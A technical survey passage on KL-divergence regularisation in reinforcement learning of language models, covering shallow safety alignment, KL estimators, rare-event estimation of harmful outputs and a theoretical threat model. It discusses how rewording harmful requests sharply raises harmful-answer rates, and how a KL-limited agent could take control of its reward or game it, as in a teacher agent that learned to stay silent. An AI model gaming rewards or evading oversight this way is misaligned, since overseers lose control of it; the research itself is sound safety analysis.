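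Refusals show most clearly that the opening of a response can determine the rest. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to base models, which had no safety training. Llama-2-7B produced harmful answers to 68.6% of them, but to only 2.1% when they started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Because the base models already tended to continue a refusal once it had begun, safety training could achieve much of its effect by changing the first few words.

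The per-token KL between the safety-trained models and their base models was highest at the first few positions. But the researchers measured it along harmful answers written by another model, so summing the values does not give the KL of a response. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) found the same early peak and later decline between a model trained with DPO and its reference.

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared the next-token distributions of Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, at each position in responses from the trained models. The distributions hardly changed at more than 98% of positions with SimpleRL, a fairly restrictive GRPO recipe, and at more than 83% with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and a looser clip. The average change was largest near the start of a response and rose slightly again at the end, but large changes could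 occur anywhere in individual responses. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

The team measured these changes with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL that never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. It shows where the policies differ but not how much KL is added by making a rare token likely. Raising a token's probability to nearly 1 gives a value close to the maximum whether its reference probability was 10⁻³ or 10⁻¹².

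To test whether the changed positions mattered, the team let the base model write the responses and inserted the trained model's token only where the two models differed strongly. For SimpleRL, an average of 38 changed tokens per response raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 8% to over 25%, the level of the trained model. For DAPO, 280 tokens raised it from 8% to over 44%. The base model could therefore build on tokens it would not have chosen itself.

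Most of those choices were not rare under the base model, though. At the strongly changed positions, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Raising a token's probability from 20% to 90% adds 1.15 nats of KL, far less than raising a one-in-a-million token to 90% would.

Some training methods do promote much rarer tokens. *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes RLRT, which encourages exploration by reversing a teacher's signals. At positions that training changed strongly, the new most likely token had a base probability below one in a thousand over ten times as often with RLRT as with the methods it was compared against. Raising such a token's probability to 50% adds at least 2.76 nats of KL at that position alone.

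A large KL at a token position can come from an unimportant change. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) looked for differences in behaviour between two models at the tokens where their KL was high. Most of its examples are formatting differences, such as whether a formula starts with one dollar sign or two. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the most likely first token of a response was between a thousand and ten million times as likely as the twentieth. A policy that always began with the twentieth token would therefore have a KL of roughly 7 to 16 nats at that position. But forcing the model to start with such tokens changed its accuracy by at most a few points.

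### Critical tokens

If a few tokens decide whether a response succeeds, a uniform KL penalty can hold back learning on exactly those tokens. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied this with an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They first taught it to add numbers of up to N digits by writing out the steps. They then used reinforcement learning on numbers with one or two more digits, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

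Most of the working was familiar to the model, but it tended to treat the longer numbers as if they were shorter. Its mistakes occurred at a few *critical tokens*, in the steps that handled the extra digits. Whenever the model got one of these tokens wrong, the final answer was wrong too. The pretrained model's predictions were also much less certain at these tokens than elsewhere.

Vassoyan and colleagues therefore made the penalty depend on the reference's certainty. Let H be the entropy of the reference's next-token distribution and H_max the largest entropy possible. Their measure of certainty is

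C = (H_max − H)/H_max,

which is 1 if the reference is sure of the next token and 0 if it finds all tokens equally likely. They multiply each token's log-ratio by C raised to some power. With a power of 10, for example, a position with C = 0.7 would keep only 2.8% of the usual penalty.

They tested the new penalty on a model that had learned to add numbers of up to seven digits and now had to handle eight. The model learned much better than with the ordinary penalty, and this held over a wide range of powers. With the new penalty, the probability of the correct choice at critical tokens rose and stayed high, whereas with the ordinary penalty it often fell back to its starting value.

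The experiment used one small model on one artificial task, and the method does not help if the reference is confidently wrong. The discount depends on the position, not the token, so wherever many continuations are plausible, such as at the start of a sentence, it also applies to words the reference would almost never choose, including harmful ones. The weighted sum is also no longer the KL of the response, so the earlier tables do not apply to it. *Se-DPO* (2026) varies the strength of the penalty by token in DPO and treats the problem as allocating a KL budget among positions.

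### Averaging over prompts

The usual training objective averages the KL over prompts. Suppose a behaviour has a reference probability of ε on every prompt, and training makes it certain on a fraction f of prompts without changing anything else. The average cost is then

f · ln(1/ε).

For f = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the average KL divergence over prompts is 0.014 nats. On each affected prompt, the policy always shows the behaviour and the divergence is 13.8 nats. A limit of one nat on the average would allow the behaviour to become certain on 7.2% of prompts. If the same limit applied to each prompt separately, the probability of the behaviour could not exceed 9.5% on any of them.

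If the behaviour occurs in 0.1% of responses to every prompt, the average KL divergence is 0.006 nats, less than half what it is when the same total number of occurrences is concentrated on particular prompts. A penalty on the average therefore discourages behaviour tied to particular prompts somewhat more.

Real training can produce very different KLs on different kinds of prompt. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method for training reasoning models to be safe, reports a KL that stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and very low on general ones. The average then depends mainly on the mix of prompts. If the KL were 20 nats on safety prompts and 0.1 on all others, the logged average would be 1.1 nats with 5% safety prompts and 0.1 with none.

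Prompts that never appear in training add nothing to the measured KL or the penalty, although training can change the policy's answers to them. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems and then tested it on college physics. With a β of 0.05 and the penalty in the reward, accuracy rose to 51%, from 28% at best before training. The policy had clearly changed on physics questions, but the KL on the training problems does not measure that change. To measure it, a developer has to sample responses to physics questions and compare their probabilities under the trained policy and the reference policy.

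Even prompts in the training set can be missing from a batch. If training affects one prompt in a thousand, a batch of 256 prompts contains none of the affected ones 77% of the time, and sampling more responses per prompt does not change this. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) therefore bounds the error from having few prompts separately from the error from having few responses per prompt. Estimating the average of 0.014 nats in the example to within about 10% would take roughly 100,000 prompts.

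### Estimating KL from samples

Suppose training raises the probability of an event from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ and scales everything else down proportionally. The true KL is 0.0017 nats, but no single batch of 1,000 responses gives an estimate close to that. 90% of batches miss the event, and their average log-ratio is −0.0001 because every response in them has become slightly less likely. A batch that contains the event once gives about 0.018 nats, ten times the true value.

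Developers use several estimators. For one sampled output with log-ratio s, the three most common are:

- k1 = s
- k2 = s²/2
- k3 = s + e^(−s) − 1

The first is the plain log-ratio. The extra term in k3, e^(−s) − 1, averages to zero over outputs drawn from π, provided π can produce every output the reference can. It usually offsets part of the fluctuation in s, and it keeps the estimate from being negative. The toy model with three outputs shows how the estimators differ.

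| | Probability under π | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 0.40 | −0.203 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| Second output | 0.40 | −0.203 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| Third output | 0.20 | 2.303 | 2.651 | 1.403 |
| Average | | 0.298 | 0.547 | 0.298 |
| Standard deviation of one sample | | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.55 |

Both k1 and k3 give the true KL on average, and k3 varies about half as much as k1. The average of k2 is too high. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that this average equals half the variance of the log-ratio plus half the squared KL, which is close to the KL only when the two policies are similar.

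Tang and Munos compared k1, k2 and k3 on a small example. With few samples, k2 and k3 had smaller errors than k1. With many samples, k2 did worst because its bias remained, and k3 did better than k1 overall.

By contrast, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found that k3 was noisier than k1. They used DPO to make a GPT-2 model write positive film reviews. The model's KL divergence from its reference averaged 6.76 nats over 512 prompts. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for k1 and 2.54 for k3. The average k3 estimate was also too low, at 6.28 nats.

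The error comes from outputs that training has suppressed. Suppose the reference produces an output 10% of the time and π produces it once in a million times. Each time this output is sampled, its k3 is about 100,000. In 99.9% of batches of 1,000, it does not appear, and the estimate is too low by about 0.1 nats. In the experiment, such outputs were negative reviews, which the original model had often written. For some prompts, the variance can be unbounded. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability in computing the ratio. The two studies probably disagree because k3 works well only if π has not made any of the reference's common outputs very rare.

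Amini and colleagues propose a *Rao–Blackwellized* estimator. It still samples responses from π, but at each position it computes the exact KL over the whole vocabulary instead of using only the sampled token. It is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of k1. Its standard deviation in the film-review test was 0.11. It needs the full next-token distributions of both models, which take a lot of memory. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with different penalties using this estimator, and another 18 using k1. Of the models with the best combinations of reward and KL, 76% were trained with the Rao–Blackwellized estimator.

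The full-vocabulary calculation also helps with some rare events. If training has raised the probability of an unusual first token from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴, the sum at the first position includes the 0.0017-nat cost in every batch, even if no response contains that token. But suppose both policies write a certain opening once in 10,000 responses, after which π always makes a threat and the reference almost never does. About nine out of ten batches of 1,000 responses don't contain this opening, so in those batches the sum is never computed at the position where the policies differ.

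An estimate of the overall KL can be accurate and still miss such an opening, because the opening contributes so little to the average. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a small simulation in which the sampling policy concentrates on one part of a rare event and neglects another. Most batches miss the neglected part but still estimate the KL well when the sampling policy comes first, because that average depends mostly on outputs the policy produces often. The same batches severely underestimate a chi-squared divergence in the opposite order, which depends mostly on the neglected outputs.

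The k1 estimator and GRPO's k3 have the correct average but give the wrong gradient when a developer puts them directly into the loss. Tang and Munos and *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) both show that k2, though biased, gives the correct gradient for a single token.

Even k2 gives only part of the gradient for a whole response if the code applies it to each token separately. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that a penalty on the whole response counts all the divergence that follows a token against that token, whereas a per-token penalty counts only the token's own. If an innocuous first word leads to a continuation that adds 10 nats of divergence, the per-token version discourages the continuation but not the first word.

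In experiments by Shah and colleagues, putting k3 into the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β they tried. Putting k1 into the reward, which gives the correct gradient for the whole response, worked better than the common choice of k3 in the loss. With β = 0.05, the average relative gain for Qwen2.5-7B was 6% on mathematics and 19% on the science questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it was 16% and 4%.

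A further error arises when training takes several steps on samples from the older policy μ. Each sampled token's KL term then needs a weight of π/μ, but Zhang and colleagues point out that GRPO omits it. The weight is close to 1 for most tokens, but it is 100 for a token whose probability has risen from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² since the model generated the batch. Without the weight, the estimate counts that token's KL term at a hundredth of its proper value.

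## How improbable rare behaviours are under real reference models

Every KL value in the earlier tables depends on ε, the event's probability under the reference policy. Making the event certain requires ln(1/ε) nats of KL, which can exceed a thousand nats for one exact text. For kinds of behaviour, researchers have estimated values from about 1 to 26 nats. Rarer behaviours surely exist, but current methods can hardly measure them.

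### One string or many

While studying errors in reward models, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024, *Catastrophic Goodhart*) changed a string of 133 tokens step by step to raise its score from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The best string they found has a log-probability of −1,339.70 nats under the language model Llama 2-chat, or a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸². It is about as improbable as random tokens, at 10.1 nats per token compared with 10.4 for a token picked at random from a vocabulary of 32,000.

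Suppose a policy outputs this string 1% of the time and otherwise copies Llama. Its KL divergence is approximately

p · ln(p/ε) = 0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1339.70) = 13.35 nats.

The formula printed in the paper has a minus sign before 1339.70, which would make the divergence negative, but the stated result of 13.35 is correct. At this divergence, the policy gains only 0.02 to 0.03 in average reward. Conditioning Llama on its best-scoring one in 630,000 outputs gives the same KL divergence, and Kwa and colleagues note that this would raise average reward far more. If the KL divergence were limited to one nat, the string could appear in at most 0.08% of outputs.

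A kind of behaviour is more likely than any single text that shows it, and how much more likely depends on the variety of those texts. For reference outputs that fall in A,

ln(1/ε) = (average of −ln π_ref(y)) − (entropy of the shares within A).

If A is a set of outputs with total probability ε, then π_ref(y) = ε · π_ref(y|A) for each y in A. Taking logarithms and averaging over π_ref(y|A) shows that the average of −ln π_ref(y) is ln(1/ε) plus the entropy of π_ref(y|A). Yang and colleagues estimated that GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, uses the word "Sorceress" in the 50 tokens after "Once upon a time" with probability 6.12 × 10⁻⁵, so ln(1/ε) is 9.7 nats. If a typical continuation with this word has a log-probability of −150 nats, the other 140 nats come from the variety of stories that contain it. A policy can make the word certain with a KL divergence of 9.7 nats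 from GPT-2 Small, but making one particular story certain would require about 150.

Confusing the probability of one exact output with the probability of a behaviour can make the behaviour look much safer than it is. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted the probability that a model reveals how to make a dangerous substance. Most of their experiments instead use the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to compute but excludes the same instructions with the ingredients in a different order. They also measured the probability of a revealing keyword once the model has written the sentence up to that point, and the share of sampled responses that contain the keyword anywhere. The last measure is closest to the behaviour, but it needs many samples and would also count responses that mention the keyword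 harmlessly.

### Why an imitator leaves simple behaviours possible

Cohen and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that some dangerous behaviours are not very rare under a reference policy. Such a policy is largely an imitator, trained to predict what people write. A developer may trust those people but can only compare a new policy with the imitator, and a policy that stays close to the imitator may not stay close to the people.

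Suppose a person never takes some action, while the imitator takes it one time in a thousand. KL(person||imitator), the excess loss that training on the person's data tries to reduce, is only 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the person. If the agent is allowed a KL divergence of one nat from the imitator, it can take the action up to 22% of the time.

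In their main argument, the reward is imperfect, and they assume that a policy with nearly the highest possible reward is dangerous, for instance because it takes control of how people assign the reward. The KL limit is supposed to keep the agent away from such policies.

In a new situation, an imitator's data do not show what the person it imitates would do. A careful imitator therefore gives some probability to actions that the person would never take, and reinforcement learning can raise that probability. A Bayesian imitator, which weighs many possible explanations of its data, should be especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviours, because a sensible prior favours simple explanations. Cohen and colleagues also argue that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in this sense, because a short program can search for the actions with the most reward, even if those actions are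 intricate.

To make this exact, they use *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised form of prediction that mixes all computable predictors. Each predictor starts with a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length of its program in bits. Let ξ be an imitator of this kind, h the history so far, U the agent's utility function, and E an event that has just happened for the first time. K(·) is the length of the shortest program that computes something. Then for any value v below the best achievable, there is a policy π that achieves more than v and satisfies

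KL(π||ξ) < Δ/ln 2, where Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)).

The constant d covers the code for a tree search, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. The last term is there because the search needs a criterion for when a policy is good enough to stop, and one can choose v to make v · ξ(h) a simple number.

For every predictor, the proof constructs a double that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts reward-seeking actions. The double's program is at most Δ bits longer than the original's, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Because the two make identical predictions before E, no amount of data from before E changes their relative weights. When E happens, the doubles together still hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, so the imitator assigns the reward-seeking plan a probability of at least 2^(−Δ).

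In the notation used here, the plan has ε ≥ 2^(−Δ), so following it with certainty takes at most Δ · ln 2 nats of KL divergence, or 13.9 nats for Δ = 20 bits. The theorem's bound is about twice as large because it divides by ln 2 where the proof supports multiplying. The proof also shows that no sequence of actions becomes more than 2^Δ times as likely as under the imitator, so replacing the KL limit with a cap on this ratio would help only if the cap were below 2^Δ.

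The bound does not depend on how much data the imitator has seen. More data helps only slightly, by using up simple events, which are no longer new once they have happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, the agent's clock will eventually reach step 10¹⁰⁰, which is easy to describe however long the history is. Because KL adds up over time, an agent can imitate until such an event occurs and save its whole KL budget for afterwards.

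However, Solomonoff induction cannot be computed, and neural networks resemble it only loosely. Cohen and colleagues call d small, but even 300 bits would put the bound at 208 nats, far above the KL budgets developers use. The theorem shows only that a high-reward policy exists near the imitator, and reinforcement learning may not find it. The result explains why a dangerous plan might require little KL divergence, but the amount is unknown because nobody has measured Δ for a real model.

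### A teacher who stops talking

To test whether an agent can adopt simple behaviours with only a small KL divergence from a real imitator, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model then close to the state of the art, wrote the student's replies and served as the reference policy. After each reply, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the student sounded. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

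The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but it was too weak to matter once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a stronger penalty kept the agent from learning anything. So they built a policy network with a fixed KL budget for the whole episode. At each token, the network sets the fraction of the remaining budget to use and mixes its own output with Mixtral's distribution so that the token uses that amount. The budget rose gradually from zero to its final value over the first half of training.

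Three experiments used 20 nats and four used 10. One of the four was discarded because its agent had learned to collect much less reward. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so many of them fit into one episode. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns.

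With 10 nats, the agent could not change the spacing or make every turn empty, but it used most of the 10 nats to move toward empty turns. In both cases, much of the KL came from the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral gave further empty turns a higher probability, so continuing the silence added little KL.

The researchers then doubled the episode length to 512 tokens and trained for longer with the same total KL budget, which halved the average KL per token. Empty turns became more frequent with a budget of 20 nats and stayed about as frequent with 10. A longer episode gives the agent more time to benefit from a switch that uses up KL budget only once.

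GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the first policy named, with 95% margins of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Cohen and colleagues point out that 10 nats can make a behaviour certain only if the reference model shows it at least once in about 22,026 (e¹⁰) times. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with empty turns. If they are right, the agent is more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the data, although it is within 10 nats of the model that imitates them.

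This is a judgement about the data, since they did not count such conversations. The figure of 22,026 also assumes that the agent always shows the behaviour. If it does so in half its episodes, a KL divergence of 10 nats is compatible with a reference probability of one in two billion. The argument therefore holds only if silence is defined loosely enough to cover nearly everything the 10-nat agent does.

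The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into a simple pattern and stay there with little KL divergence. It does not test whether policies with maximal reward are simple in general, and silence is a bad result but not a catastrophic one. It also used a base model from before the end of 2024, without the safety training that most reference policies now have. Later measurements show that safety training often makes harmful answers rare without removing them.

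### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

The simplest way to measure ε is to sample from the reference policy and count how often the behaviour occurs. Yang and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ with a relative error of 10% would take about 10¹¹ samples.

*Importance sampling* needs far fewer samples. It draws responses from a modified model that shows the behaviour more often, and weights each hit by its probability under the reference divided by its probability under the modified model. The best modified model is the reference conditioned on the behaviour, because every sample is then a hit with weight exactly ε. This conditioned model is also the policy that makes the behaviour certain at the lowest KL, so a researcher who estimates ε well in this way has come close to building the policy that a KL limit is meant to prevent.

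Yang and colleagues' method, *Iterative Unalignment*, trains a copy of the model to produce the event. A KL penalty keeps the copy close to the original and is strengthened when the sample weights become too uneven. Training uses a substitute signal, such as the probability of a target word at each position, so it needs no examples of the event.

They tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. For 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ (16.1 to 20.7 nats), 95% of estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of 15 of the true value. A factor of 15 changes ln(1/ε) by only 2.7 nats. The method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events this rare, including the computation used to train the copy.

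The table converts some of their probabilities for text that GPT-2 writes after "Once upon a time".

| Event | Tokens | Probability ε | ln(1/ε), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier is over 99.9% sure that the text is profane | 50 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 6.5 |
| Contains "the", "was" and "village" in any order | 10 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.4 |
| Contains them in that order | 10 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.1 |
| Contains "the", "was" and "connect" in that order | 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 13.6 |

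Most of these events are harmless. Yang and colleagues chose them because they could check the answers independently, which isn't possible for most real failures. For a single word, for instance, they can add up its next-token probabilities along ordinary samples to get a precise value even if the word never appears.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) searches for rare outputs by repeatedly altering a text and tending to keep changes that raise a score. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, this approach worked for moderately rare events but found no examples of events with a probability below about 10⁻⁵ (11.5 nats).

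Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They generate many responses in parallel and pause at intervals to group the partial texts, using the model's internal activations to judge which might lead to the rare event. They then copy texts in promising groups that have few members and remove some from crowded groups. Each group's total weight stays the same, so the probability estimate is correct on average however the texts are grouped. A poor grouping only increases the number of samples needed. The same samples can also be reused for a different definition of the event, whereas a model modified for one definition may fail on another.

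### Harmful answers from safety-trained models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models give harmful answers, which is closer to what developers fear. Five safety-trained open models received 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around refusals, and an automatic judge decided which answers were harmful. The table compares one answer per request, generated by always taking the most likely token, with 10,000 sampled answers.

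| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If the probability of a harmful answer to a request were below 5 × 10⁻⁶, there would be a less than 5% chance of seeing one in 10,000 samples. Most of the requests that produced a harmful answer therefore probably have an ln(1/ε) below about 12 nats. If 10,000 samples contain no harmful answer, we can conclude only that ln(1/ε) is probably above 8 nats.

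Even a low error rate in the judge matters when harmful answers are this rare. If the judge mistook one harmless answer in 10,000 for a harmful one, 63% of perfectly safe requests would appear in the last column. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge errs less often than this, at least on Olmo's refusals.

For rarer answers, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made each model less likely to refuse by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, then reweighted the results. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and its estimates mostly agreed with those from plain sampling. They then had another model, Grok-3, reword each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. The next table shows two requests and, for each model, the rewording with the highest estimate.

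| Request | Model | Original: ε | Nats | Rewording: ε | Nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to make someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 26.0 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 6.5 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 15.8 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 6.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | – | 0.14 | 2.0 |
| How to spread xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 13.9 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 15.9 | 0.28 | 1.3 |
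| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.5 | 0.45 | 0.8 |

The smallest values are the least certain. Plain sampling with 10,000 answers can confirm probabilities only down to about 10⁻⁴, and importance sampling gives too low a value if the modified model rarely produces some kinds of harmful answer that the original would give. The estimate of zero for Qwen means only that no sample was harmful. The values in the last two columns may be somewhat too high because each is the highest of 25 noisy estimates, although plain sampling from the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers about as often as predicted.

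The effect of wording is still far too large to be noise. For Phi-4, rewording the first request makes a harmful answer 300 million times as likely. With a KL budget of one nat on each prompt, training could raise the probability of a harmful answer to about 4.6% for the original and 24% for the rewording. A developer who measured ε only on the original wording would badly misjudge how rare the behaviour is, but would be less wrong about how likely training could make it within that budget.

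A single prompt is a poor guide, so it helps to know how low ln(1/ε), the KL needed to make the behaviour certain on a prompt, falls across many prompts. Jones and colleagues forecast this from small samples. They compute −ln(ln(1/ε)) for each prompt and find that its highest values grow roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The lowest KL needed on any of n prompts therefore falls roughly as a power of n. If it were 20 nats among a hundred prompts and 16 among a thousand, the forecast would be 12.8 among ten thousand and 10.2 among a hundred thousand.

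They tested the rule on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, with prompts that another model wrote to obtain instructions for 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest output probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, or 2.3 nats, of the actual value. Over all sample sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or 3.9 nats, and 34% of forecasts were too low. These figures are for the probability of one fixed sentence per substance. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku that counted any sampled response with the keyword, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, partly because the probabilities were much higher.

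Some published "rare event" probabilities describe prompts rather than outputs, so they cannot be converted in this way. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates how often a random prompt leads to extremely long or repetitive text when the model always outputs its most likely token. This behaviour occurred in all 12 models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the estimated probability depends on an artificial distribution of prompts, and training changes only how the model answers them. The behaviour may still have an ε close to 1 on a one-in-a-million prompt.

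### Where a KL limit does block an output

A KL limit still works against outputs whose reference probability is zero or extremely small, such as the high-scoring string that Kwa and colleagues found. Some behaviours are also this improbable because they require a specific string. For example, the reference model writes out a given random 128-bit key that it has never seen with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so making that output certain takes 88.7 nats. Under a limit of one nat, a policy can write out the key at most 1.2% of the time.

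A behaviour people never show can still have a substantial probability under a model that imitates them. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose a different reference, a *pessimistic imitator* that asks for help when it is unsure. It keeps a set of the most plausible predictors of the person's behaviour. It gives each action the lowest probability that any predictor in the set assigns, so an action has zero probability if even one predictor assigns it zero.

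Suppose the set contains two predictors. The first gives three actions the probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the second gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The pessimistic imitator gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0. These add up to 0.9, and with the remaining 0.1 probability it asks a person what to do.

The set includes each predictor whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all predictors that are at least as plausible, itself included. If α is small enough, the true description of the person stays in the set forever with high probability. The imitator then never gives an action more probability than the person would, which means that

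KL(π||person) ≤ KL(π||pessimistic imitator).

Any KL budget relative to the imitator is therefore also a KL budget relative to the person, so the agent cannot do anything the person would never do, even in new situations.

The drawback is that the agent must sometimes stop and ask. In the example, an agent that always acts has a KL of at least ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, from the imitator at that step. A hundred such steps would use up at least 10 nats, even if the agent otherwise matched the imitator. Asking becomes rarer with experience, since the cubed probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time.

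Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might fail to account for the same possibility. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far an agent can surpass it. The guarantee covers only actions the person never takes, so a harmful action the person takes rarely can still become common.

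## When a reward is large enough to pay the cost

Under a KL budget, the reference probability ε and the size of the budget determine how common a rare behaviour can become. Most developers instead use a KL penalty, which sets no limit on the divergence. The best policy then makes a rare behaviour common if that behaviour earns at least about β·ln(1/ε) in extra reward, where β is the penalty coefficient.

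### The reweighted reference

The policy that maximises expected reward minus β·KL(π||π_ref) is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where r(y) is the reward of output y and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's outputs. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = β · ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns the score of any policy π into

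β · ln Z − β · KL(π||π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is never positive. It is zero only when π = π*.

Suppose an event A earns Δ more reward than everything else. The formula then multiplies every output in A by the same factor relative to the others, so

p/(1−p) = exp(Δ/β) · ε/(1−ε).

The event's probability reaches 50% when Δ = β · ln((1−ε)/ε), which is almost exactly β · ln(1/ε) for a rare event. For the table's values of β = 0.05 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this threshold is 0.69.

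| Reward gap Δ | Factor on the odds | Probability of the event | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 403 | 0.04% | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 22,026 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 163,000 | 14% | 1.5 |
| 0.69 | 985,000 | 50% | 6.2 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 million | 90% | 12.1 |
| 1.0 | 485 million | 99.8% | 13.8 |

The switch from rare to common is sharp because the reward and the KL penalty both grow almost in proportion to p. Each extra percentage point of probability adds 0.01 · Δ to the expected reward and, over most of the range, a nearly constant amount to the penalty, as the marginal penalty in log-odds showed. If the added reward exceeds the added penalty for one point, it does so for nearly every point, so the best policy gives the output a probability close to 1.

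Raising the event's probability from 10% to 90% takes an increase of 4.4β in the reward gap, whatever ε is. The threshold is higher for rarer events, so this increase is a smaller fraction of it. The increase is 32% of the threshold for ε = 10⁻⁶ and 4% for an exact text with ε = 10⁻⁴⁸.

The next table gives the reward gap at which an event reaches 50%.

| Reference probability ε | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 |
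|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.014 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 1.38 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.028 | 0.28 | 1.38 | 2.76 |
| 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.11 | 1.11 | 5.53 | 11.05 |

If rewards run from 0 to 1, a β of 0.1 keeps every event rarer than one in 22,000 below 50%, while a β of 0.05 does so only for events rarer than one in 485 million. Smaller values restrain the policy very little. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of β = 0.001 with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The optimal policy then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues that when the penalty is weak, the optimal policy itself tends to concentrate its probability.

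### Competition from other rewarded outputs

The threshold β·ln(1/ε) assumes that no other output earns a high reward. Outputs with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as they had under the reference policy. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this known result as its baseline. On this account, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail check makes accepted answers more common but doesn't change their relative frequencies.

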